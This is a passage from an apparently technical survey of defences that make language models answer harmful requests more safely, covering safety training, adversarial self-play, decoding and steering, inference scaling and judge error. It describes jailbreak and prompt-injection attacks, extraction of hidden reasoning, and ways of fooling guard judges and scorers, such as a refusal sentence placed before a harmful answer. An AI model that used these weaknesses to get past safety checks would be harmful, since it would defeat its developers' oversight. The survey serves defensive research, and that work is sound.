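With invented scores for the gas question, working instructions might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of $1\times0=0$. A bare refusal might get $0.1\times1=0.1$, and a refusal that explains how to avoid accidents $0.6\times1=0.6$. Training would favor the last answer. But multiplying the scores doesn't set a hard limit on safety violations. An answer with a minor violation, scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, would get 0.63 and beat the entirely safe refusal's 0.6.

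Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and used a reasoning model to judge the answers. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about equally safe on plainly malicious prompts. It failed slightly more often on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, although the researchers think those extra failures were probably mild. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also over one point more helpful on a four-point scale.

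Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's in 30%, with the rest tied. This suggests that the main benefit in the controlled experiment was helpfulness, with at most a modest gain in safety.

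The difference between o3 and GPT-5 was larger. GPT-5's share of safe answers was nine percentage points higher on prompts with an unclear purpose and ten points higher on malicious ones, but the models also differed in other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The study reports no test with an adaptive attacker. Real traffic gives a reasonable picture of ordinary users, but an attacker could start from a general answer and push for one more detail at a time. Yuan and colleagues describe this tactic when they discuss earlier jailbreaks.

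### Training an attacker and a defender together

Another approach is to include an adaptive attacker in training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites plain requests, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious, and the defender answers the rewritten prompts. A guard classifier judges the result, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. The defender also loses points for refusing harmless requests, so it can't win by refusing everything.

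Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee about the end point of a simplified version of this game. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. At such a point, the defender's strategy $\pi_D^*$ satisfies

$$\forall x:\ r\big(x,\pi_D^*(x)\big)\ge 0$$

At equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt $x$ earns a reward of at least zero, which counts as safe. The theorem assumes that a refusal earns exactly zero. Since the defender could always refuse, its average reward at equilibrium must be at least zero. If its reward on some prompt were negative, the attacker could do better by sending only that prompt, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium.

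The theorem covers every prompt, but it guarantees safety only as the reward model measures it. If the defender samples its answers at random, the argument above bounds only its average reward on each prompt, so an occasional answer could still be harmful. The biggest problem is reaching the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in practice, and their trained models clearly did not reach it.

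The researchers trained five open-weight models, and the table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. They measured attack success on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, and chat quality as the model's adjusted win rate against GPT-4o.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
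| Defence against fixed attacks, plus ordinary answers | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary answers | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play by itself blocked the most attacks but made the model much worse at ordinary conversation. Mixing in examples of the original model's normal answers restored chat quality but lost some of the safety gain. Even so, self-play did considerably better than training against fixed attacks. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks when the normal answers were left out, and about the same time when they were included.

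Liu and colleagues also used attacks that respond to the defender's behaviour. PAIR, which repeatedly revises a failed prompt, succeeded 10.8% of the time on the trained 14-billion-parameter model, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. The training game consisted of single exchanges, which may partly explain the proportionally smaller improvement against X-Teaming.

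In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) first train an attacker on single prompts and multi-turn attacks, then alternate between updating the attacker and the defender. Their defenders are competitive on safety and remain generally useful. However, the attackers tend to use fewer kinds of attack as training goes on, so the defender practises against a shrinking share of what a real attacker might try. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In their self-play game, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

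### A statistical test at the end of training

None of these experiments tells a developer how confident to be that a newly trained model stays within a chosen limit on harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this purpose. Their method trains two scoring models on human comparisons. One gives each answer a reward for helpfulness, and the other gives it a cost for harm, where a cost above zero counts as harmful. The developer chooses a limit $b$ on the average cost and an acceptable error probability $\delta$. The procedure then works as follows:

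1. Divide the available prompts into a training set and a held-out test set.
2. Train the model to maximise reward under a pessimistic constraint, $\hat\mu+K\hat\sigma\le b$. Here $\hat\mu$ is the average cost of sampled answers, $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $K$ sets a margin that gives the model a better chance of passing the final test.
3. Have the trained model answer $m$ held-out prompts, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its true average cost:

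$$U=\bar C+\frac{\hat\sigma_C}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,m-1}$$

4. Return the model if $U\le b$. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

Here, $\bar C$ and $\hat\sigma_C$ are the average and standard deviation of the held-out costs, and $t_{1-\delta,m-1}$ is a standard statistical value that increases with the confidence the developer requires. Suppose the limit is zero, $\delta$ is 10%, the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 6. With 4,000 held-out prompts, $U$ is about −0.38 and the model passes. With 100 prompts, $U$ is about 0.27 and the same model fails for lack of evidence.

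What the theorem guarantees is

$$\Pr(\text{the procedure returns a model with true average cost above }b)\le\delta$$

This guarantee applies to the whole procedure over repeated draws of the data. It doesn't mean that a model that has passed is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. If training always produced models slightly above the limit, then with $\delta=10\%$ up to one in ten of them could pass by luck, and every model that passed would be over the limit. A developer who keeps retraining and testing on the same held-out prompts until a model passes can also no longer rely on the original $\delta$.

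The limit also applies to the average cost, not the share of harmful answers. If 90% of answers have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 20, the average is −2.5, which is well within a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful.

The proof assumes that the average of the held-out costs roughly follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large samples, and that future prompts come from the same distribution as the held-out prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can break the second assumption by changing their prompts, which weakens the guarantee. They didn't test an adaptive attacker.

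The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and compared the new method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a similar constraint but no final test. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers better for harmlessness in 46% of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 29%. For helpfulness, the figures were 55% and 30%, so the added caution did not visibly make the answers less helpful.

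To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model with $\delta=10\%$, and it never returned a model over the limit. With zero failures in 30 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%, just below the promised 10%. Every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test catches a candidate over the limit.

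### Changing token probabilities

A developer can also intervene, without changing the weights, in decoding, the step that turns a model's token probabilities into text. SafeInfer, which Banerjee and colleagues introduced in 2024, first uses examples of safe answers to shift the model's internal state, then adjusts the choice of tokens using probabilities optimised for safety.

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes two related methods. SafeDecoding compares the model with a small "safety expert" model and favours the tokens that the expert rates as safer. RAIN has the model evaluate its own partial answer and rewind when necessary, so it generates some of the text more than once. InferenceGuard, a later decoding method, comes with a mathematical proof.

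A simple rule for combining a model with an expert would give token $i$ the score

$$P(i)+a\,[P_E(i)-P(i)]$$

where $P$ is the model's probability, $P_E$ is the expert's, and $a$ controls how strongly the expert intervenes. The software sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose a jailbreak leads the model to open with "Sure" 60% of the time, while the expert gives that opening a probability of 5%. With $a=0.5$, the combined probability is 32.5%. With $a=2$, the score is negative and the system never opens with "Sure".

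The calculation depends on the expert recognising the attack. If the expert also misses the attack in the story version of the gas question, both models will give "Sure" a high probability and the adjustment will change little. An expert that refuses too readily would make refusals of harmless questions more likely. The developer of a closed model can add such a rule, but outsiders generally can't, because they would need to control the choice of every token.

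### Adjusting the prompt's internal representation

Before a model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Saglam and Kalogerias make small changes to these numbers while leaving the visible prompt as it is. Their system first generates an answer and sends it to OpenAI's moderation service, which scores it in 13 categories of harm. The highest score is the one the system tries to reduce. Write $\Phi(X)$ for that score when the prompt has embeddings $X$. The system adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings $N$ times, generates a new answer each time, and estimates which direction increases the score:

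$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

The number $\mu$ sets the size of the noise. Noise gets a positive weight in $g$ if it raises the harm score and a negative weight if it lowers the score. The system moves the embeddings a short way against $g$ and tries again, stopping when the score falls below 0.1 or after ten rounds.

The researchers tested five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters and compared their method with three other defences on Llama 3.1-8B. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt, RESTA adds random noise to the embeddings, and both then combine the results. AdaSteer changes the model's internal activations. The table shows how many prompts led to answers that the moderation service flagged as harmful.

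| Defence on Llama 3.1-8B | 2,000 disguised harmful prompts (WildJailbreak) | 400 direct harmful prompts (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 218 | 17 |
| SmoothLLM | 122 | 13 |
| RESTA | 199 | 25 |
| AdaSteer | 85 | 22 |
| Test-Time Safety Alignment | 0 | 0 |

The system keeps changing its answer until it passes the same service that scores the experiment, which makes the zeros less impressive. A filter that withheld every flagged answer would also score zero. The system's potential advantage over such a filter is that the user still gets an answer, but the main results don't measure how useful that answer is. Harm scores didn't rise on 210 harmless prompts, but that doesn't show whether the answers stayed as helpful. The experiment also covered only the first 128 tokens of each answer, so it couldn't detect harmful instructions that came later.

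Gemma 3-1B, the smallest model, gave 278 flagged answers to the disguised prompts before the treatment and 59 afterwards. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that its safety training may be too weak, or its embeddings too small, for the search to find a safe answer nearby. They conclude that their method strengthens existing safety training but can't fully replace it.

For Llama, the adjustment took about 12 seconds per treated prompt. Only 218 of the 2,000 disguised prompts needed it, so the average was a little over one second per prompt, excluding the moderation check on the others. The main experiments don't include an adaptive attacker, who might look for answers that are harmful but receive a low moderation score. The method requires access to the embeddings, so a closed model's developer could use it but its customers couldn't.

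### Steering activations

AdaSteer intervenes deeper in the model. As the model processes text, each layer produces activations, the intermediate numbers from which the next layer works. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that separates, for example, requests the model refuses from requests it answers. During inference, the software moves the activations $a$ along that direction $v$:

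$$a'=a+cv$$

A larger $c$ pushes the model harder towards refusal. If $c$ is the same for every prompt, a push strong enough to stop a jailbreak may also make the model refuse harmless questions. AdaSteer therefore chooses the strength separately for each prompt, using a small calibration set. The additions take much less computation than generating several complete answers.

In a comparison by Saglam and Kalogerias, AdaSteer cut flagged answers to disguised requests by 61%, more than SmoothLLM or RESTA. On direct requests it did slightly worse than no defence, with 22 flagged answers out of 400 compared with 17. The researchers attribute this to steering directions that come from a fixed calibration set and may not suit other kinds of prompt, but the difference is small enough that chance could explain it. The comparison also comes from a rival team, although they used AdaSteer's published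 settings.

More recent steering methods try to give the user a more helpful response than a bare refusal. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), an earlier method called SafeSteer moves activations towards safe content for the relevant category of harm. ALTSTEER aims to keep the model's decision to refuse but steer the wording towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. For the gas question, that could mean declining to give instructions while explaining how to prevent an accident. Safe-completion training produces similar responses by changing the model's weights.

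Steering also raises the question of how well different safeguards work together. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists combining several layers of safeguards as an open problem. For instance, a guard classifier that reads the model's activations might need recalibrating if another safeguard has already changed them.

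## Experiments on spending more computation per answer

A developer can also try to make answers safer by using more computation for each one, which is known as inference scaling. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or the system can generate several answers, or several continuations of a partial answer, and keep whichever looks safest. This approach is attractive because, unlike training against known jailbreaks, it doesn't require the developer to predict the attack.

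### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's o1 models

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks. They varied the amount of reasoning they requested and the attacker's effort, then measured how often the attacks succeeded.

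Most of the tasks had unambiguous rules. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker wrote that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. Some attacks filled the space with examples of the wrong behaviour, and the attacker's effort was measured by the length of the text. In others, an automated attacker revised its text after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. More effort by the attacker raised the success rate, but for any fixed amount of effort the rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The pattern was similar when the model answered questions from web pages that contained hidden instructions.

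This is a trend in measurements, and Zaremba and colleagues leave open whether attack success would tend to zero in every setting.

The researchers applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests and scored each model on the worst tenth of its answers. Longer reasoning improved this score almost steadily. But when an automated attacker could reword the requests freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

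Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. One reworded request asked how people had plagiarised academic work in the past. The model described copying without attribution and paraphrasing without citation. The automated judge marked the answer as assistance with wrongdoing, but the researchers saw nothing in it that broke the rules. The gas question is similarly ambiguous. Someone might ask why labels warn against mixing certain cleaning products, and a useful safety answer has to name the products. A judge that compares this answer with the original request for instructions may well mark it as harmful.

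Longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but it can't settle what the rule should be. Even with unlimited reasoning, a model would at best follow its own rules perfectly. The measured success rate of attacks would then equal the share of cases in which those rules and the judge disagree, and an attacker who can reword requests will look for those cases.

This explanation is convenient for a developer because it attributes the failures to the judge. The researchers also ran a test with human judges, which partly addresses this concern. Forty experienced attackers, who didn't know how much reasoning the model was using, tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules. They continued at each of five reasoning levels until they had 20 successful prompts, which the researchers then tried at the other levels.

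| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Successful prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the work an attack required. This is a real benefit, but it is far from making attack success tend to zero. Each level had only 20 successes, so the differences between the middle levels are probably noise.

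Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so become easier to attack, although o1-preview resisted it much better. Attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, at every requested reasoning level except the lowest. The researchers suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops in those cases. Developers can watch for both problems because the length of the reasoning is easy to measure.

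### When the reasoning is visible

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly. If a model reached its limit, they cut off the reasoning and prompted it for the final answer. If it was about to stop early, they added "Wait" so that it would continue.

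Judged only by final answers, the results were much the same as OpenAI's. As the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that one model, QwQ-32B, ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Its success rate at keeping a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the prompt told the model clearly what to do. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests, which came with no such rule. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every length.

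The results changed when Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the reasoning text contained harmful content, a secret or compliance with an injected instruction, even if the final answer was safe. By this measure, one model's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

Part of this decline follows from the measure. Let $E_L$ be the event that harmful content appears somewhere in the first $L$ tokens. Adding tokens can't remove content that is already there, so

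$$\Pr(E_L)\le\Pr(E_{L+1})$$

If every token also carries at least some fixed risk $p_*$, whatever came before it, then

$$\Pr(E_L)\ge 1-(1-p_*)^L$$

If every token carries at least a one in 10,000 risk of harmful output, the chance of harm somewhere in the response is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This fixed minimum is a strong assumption, because the risk may be almost zero once a model has started to refuse.

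How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who injects an instruction usually wants the model to act on it, so a mention of it in the reasoning does little harm, but one who wants the gas instructions or a password can read them there. Wu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who studies the reasoning and adapts the next prompt to it, which could make visible reasoning more dangerous than it was in their tests.

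Developers of closed models commonly hide the raw reasoning, but attackers in a public competition got each of two o1 models to reveal it at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't prevent a model from making unsafe tool calls while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated such tools for an open-weight model, and the share of cases in which it avoided unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

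### Which models benefit

Longer reasoning protected OpenAI's models much less when the attack was in an image. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified about 46% of a set of subtly altered pictures, and still misclassified 39% with the most reasoning tested. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which holds that a model can apply its instructions to an attacked input only if it can still make sense of that input. If so, extra computation should help most when training has already made the model somewhat robust to similar attacks.

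They tested this on models that answer questions about images. The table shows how many of 200 altered images each of three related models classified correctly, with and without written reasoning.

| Earlier training against altered images | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.5 points |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 points |
| Extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 points |

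The gains are in the predicted order, but the differences between them are too small to be reliable with only 200 images. A stronger attack, which used the model's internal calculations to alter an image step by step, gave a clearer result. The researchers added computation by repeating a defensive instruction in the prompt five times. The average number of steps an attack needed rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the untrained model, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the extensively trained one.

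All this evidence comes from experiments on images, mostly with small models, so the hypothesis remains untested on text jailbreaks. If it holds there, longer reasoning would add to safety training but couldn't replace it, and it would help least against attacks unlike anything in the training data.

Newer experiments on text give some reason to doubt that models deliberate much over safety. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models with 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, chosen to be difficult. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, where guessing would score 50%.

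Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an outcome can be predictable simply because a prompt is easy, so they also tested what the reasoning changed. They cut the reasoning off after the first fifth and generated eight separate answers from that point, which nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. When they compared each model with its reasoning on and off, the usual outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning did change the outcome, it made three of the models more willing to answer both harmful and harmless prompts and the fourth more likely to refuse both, without making any of them better at telling the two kinds apart.

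Results on other recent models vary. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from a long text. More reasoning effort led to more refusals, presumably because the model first has to work out what the request is for, but the models still gave some harmful answers. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an automated attacker's prompt injections succeeded in 19.4% of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Terra at low reasoning effort and 17.6% at high effort.

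### Searching for a safe answer

A system can also generate alternatives and choose among them instead of lengthening one line of reasoning. The simplest method, best-of-N, generates $N$ complete answers, rates each with a scoring model, and returns the highest-rated. Tree search scores partial answers as the model writes them, drops the weak ones, and extends the rest. It might seem more efficient because it can abandon a bad answer early.

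In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They attacked Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, by supplying the first words of a compliant answer and having the model continue. With roughly 90 trillion arithmetic operations (90 TFLOP), the attack success rate was about 0.5 with best-of-N, 0.7 with beam search and 0.8 with Monte Carlo tree search. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers at each step, and Monte Carlo tree search can also look ahead.

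The scoring model accounts for most of the difference. Tree search has to run an ordinary scoring model $K$ times to choose among $K$ possible next tokens. With ten candidates at each of 32 steps, that is 320 runs for one answer, whereas best-of-N needs only one. Considering four continuations instead of two reduced the attack success rate against beam search from 78% to 56%, but raised the computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Qiu and colleagues also point out that a search for the answer to a mathematics problem can check whether several attempts agree, which doesn't work for open-ended requests.

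Their solution changes what the scoring model produces. An ordinary one takes a partial answer $s$ followed by a possible next token $a$ and returns a single score, $R(sa)$. The new scoring model $M$ takes only $s$ and returns a whole list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

$$M(s)_a\approx R(sa)\quad\text{for every next token }a$$

One run now replaces $K$ runs, so the 320 runs in the example become 32. Qiu and colleagues built $M$ by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard classifier, on four million scores for partial texts. Most of its predictions were within one point of the original classifier's score, on a scale from −10 to 10. The search never picks a token that was missing from the training data, because $M$'s score for it would be arbitrary. The search also stores calculations for openings that different answers share, so it doesn't repeat them.

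The resulting method, SAFFRON-1, had the lowest attack success in a comparison at equal computation on two sets of harmful requests.

| Method | HEx-PHI | Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

Attack success on HEx-PHI continued to fall as SAFFRON-1 used more computation, by about 5 to 12 percentage points each time the researchers doubled the number of partial answers it kept. But attack success was still 33.6% with 64 partial answers, and the experiment does not show that further doubling would bring it near zero. Unlike some methods that search with a safety budget, SAFFRON-1 comes with no proof about harm.

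The experiment covered one fairly small model, one kind of attack and answers of at most 32 tokens, too short to show harmful instructions that would appear later in a response. Qiu and colleagues examined answer quality only through selected examples. They also note that the method protects only closed models.

### The limit set by an imperfect judge

Another way to use extra computation is to reject bad answers and try again. Suppose a system draws answers to one prompt until a judge passes one. A share $p$ of the model's answers is harmful. The judge misses a share $m$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Each draw then has three possible results:

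- The answer is harmful and passes, with probability $pm$.
- The answer is harmless and passes, with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$.
- The judge rejects the answer, with probability $r=1-pm-(1-p)(1-f)$, and the system draws again.

The system returns a harmful answer if one passes on the first draw, or on the second after one rejection, and so on. Adding these probabilities gives

$$pm\,(1+r+r^2+\cdots)=\frac{pm}{1-r}=\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

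With $p=0.2$, $m=0.05$ and $f=0.1$, this is $0.01/0.73$, or about 1.4%. If the system stops after one draw, it returns a harmful answer 1.0% of the time and no answer 27% of the time. With three draws, the figures are about 1.3% and 2%. Retrying gives more users an answer, but about 1.4% of the returned answers are still harmful, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of retries.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

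$$\frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmless}}\text{ after judging}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m}{1-f}$$

In the example, the judge divides the odds of harm by 18 only once, so if a jailbreak raises $p$ to 0.9, a third of the returned answers are still harmful. That share would be higher if the jailbreak also made the judge miss more harmful answers.

More computation can improve safety indirectly, because extra draws can replace the harmless answers that a stricter judge rejects. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces the share of harmful answers missed to 1% but wrongly flags half of the harmless ones. With $p=0.2$, the harmful share falls from 1.4% to 0.5%, and the average number of draws rises from 1.4 to 2.5. Tightening the threshold helps only while it removes a larger share of the remaining harmful answers than of the remaining harmless ones. If the judge rates some harmful answers as safe as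 the best harmless ones, no threshold will remove them.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar limit in programming. They had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a small set of tests, then checked that program with a much larger set. Weaker models more often produced faulty programs that passed the small set. As a result, some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by a strong model, even with unlimited retries. The researchers then assigned a benefit to each correct program and a penalty to each faulty one that passed the small set. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for a faulty program was larger than the benefit of a correct one, the best number could be zero.

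Their explanation also matters for safety. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is more likely to be faulty. Similarly, a safety filter may face a prompt to which nearly every answer is harmful. The formula above holds for a single prompt, and averaging $p$ over different prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose a fifth of prompts always lead to harmful answers and the rest never do, so the average $p$ is still 0.2. If the judge's errors on separate answers are independent, one draw gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, ten draws to 8%, and unlimited draws to the full 20%, because the judge eventually accepts a harmful answer to each of those prompts. Allowing only a few retries before abstaining is therefore a safeguard in itself.

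Results also depend on what the system does when judging fails. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive models write three solutions to each programming problem and then choose one. On average, this scored 8.6 percentage points below answering once, partly because the choosing step sometimes returned nothing usable. Using the first available solution in those cases raised the average to 3.6 points above answering once. This fallback is sensible for programming, but a safety filter that used it would release unchecked answers.

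### Several judges

A developer can reduce $m$ by adding judges, but this helps less if the judges make the same mistakes. The table continues the example with $p=0.2$ and judges that each miss 5% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. False alarms are independent unless the judges are identical.

| Arrangement | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful share of returned answers |
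|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Two must both approve, independent errors | 0.25% | 19% | 0.08% |
| Two must both approve, second judge misses half of what the first misses | 2.5% | 19% | 0.8% |
| Two identical judges | 5% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 0.7% | 2.8% | 0.2% |

A second judge makes the system about 18 times safer if its errors are independent of the first judge's. Most of that benefit disappears if it misses half of what the first judge misses, even though its overall error rate may be the same. A developer therefore needs to measure how often both judges miss the same cases.

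Ri and colleagues used four guard classifiers from different developers to label refusals, and counted an answer as a refusal only if at least three agreed. This vote removes mistakes made by only one classifier, but not those that all four share. Shared mistakes are plausible, since developers often train judges on similar data. For instance, in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, putting a refusal sentence before a harmful answer often caused all three general-purpose models to misjudge it. An attacker who knows of such a weakness can exploit it, and the figures in the table that assume independent errors would then be far too optimistic. Shared failures could also be a problem when sampling from several models instead of adding judges.

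### Choosing answers that fool the scorer

Best-of-N may also choose an answer whose score is too high, because it selects the highest score and the scoring model only approximates what the developer wants. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as the point beyond which more selection lowers the true quality of answers while their scores continue to rise.

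Many systems combine a safety filter with a scoring model. They draw $N$ answers, discard those the filter flags, and return whichever of the rest scores highest for quality. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how this can undo much of the filter's work. If the system picked at random among the answers that pass, the chance of a harmful one would be

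$$\kappa=\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

which is the 1.4% from the retry example. Picking the highest score can push the risk far above this. On the gas question, a scorer that rewards helpfulness may well prefer working instructions to any harmless reply. If it always does, the system returns harmful instructions whenever at least one harmful answer gets past the filter, which happens with probability

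$$1-(1-pm)^N$$

With $pm=0.01$, this probability is 1% for one draw, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Wachi and colleagues prove more generally that the probability of harm approaches 1 as the number of draws grows if, among answers that pass the filter, harmful ones are sufficiently more likely than harmless ones to get very high scores. This can happen even if the filter and the scorer are both very accurate on average, because the outcome depends on the few highest-scoring answers.

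The scorer may also favour harmless answers, in which case more draws help. But in the researchers' experiments with language models, harmful results rose with the number of draws because harmful answers that had passed the filter became more likely to outscore every harmless one.

The system can return a harmful answer only if at least one gets past the filter, so the probability of returning one is at most $Npm$, however bad the scorer is. If one draw in a million produces a harmful answer that passes the filter, choosing among 16 answers gives a risk of at most 16 in a million. It is hard to establish that $pm$ is this small, particularly for jailbreaks that nobody has seen.

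Wachi and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't depend on $N$. It requires the system to favour high scores only moderately, so that its choices stay close to a random pick among the answers that pass. Let $C$ measure how strongly the choice concentrates on particular answers, with $C=1$ for a random pick. The probability $H$ of returning a harmful answer then satisfies

$$H\le\kappa+\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

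With $\kappa=1.4\%$, even a mild preference of $C=1.1$ allows a risk of up to about 5%, and $C=2$ allows up to about 13%. These are worst cases, and the actual risk may be much lower. Picking at random keeps the risk at exactly $\kappa$ but loses the quality improvement that best-of-N is meant to provide.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes a variant of best-of-N that provably eliminates reward hacking when quality is measured by how often an answer wins a comparison with another. The result concerns errors in the scoring model, and the method doesn't remove harmful answers that a separate safety filter has let through.

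## Bounds on how often a given model answers harmfully

The formulas for retries and best-of-N depend on $p$, the share of a model's answers to a prompt that are harmful, so using them requires measuring $p$. A well-trained model may answer harmfully too rarely for an ordinary test to detect, but statistical methods can still bound the share. For a single prompt $x_0$, the quantity to bound is $h(x_0)$, the probability that the judge labels a randomly drawn answer harmful.

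### Counting harmful answers

The most direct method is to ask the same question many times and count. Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent answers to the gas question and the judge flags $x$ of them. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, turns this count into a lower limit $\underline p$ and an upper limit $\overline p$. Nazeri and colleagues apply it to language models. At 95% confidence, the limits solve

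$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom nk\,\underline p^{\,k}(1-\underline p)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom nk\,\overline p^{\,k}(1-\overline p)^{n-k}=0.025$$

The upper limit is the harm rate at which a count of $x$ or lower would have a 2.5% probability, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count of $x$ or higher would have that same probability. If many testers followed this procedure, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

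When no harmful answer comes up, the lower limit is zero and the second equation becomes $(1-\overline p)^n=0.025$, so

$$\overline p=1-0.025^{1/n}$$

For $n=1{,}000$ this is 0.37%. A tester who has seen 1,000 harmless answers in a row still can't rule out about 3,700 harmful answers per million. Ten times as many samples bring the limit down only about tenfold:

| Harmless answers in a row | Upper limit of the 95% interval | Harmful answers per million it allows |
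|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% | 71,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 370 |
| 3.7 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

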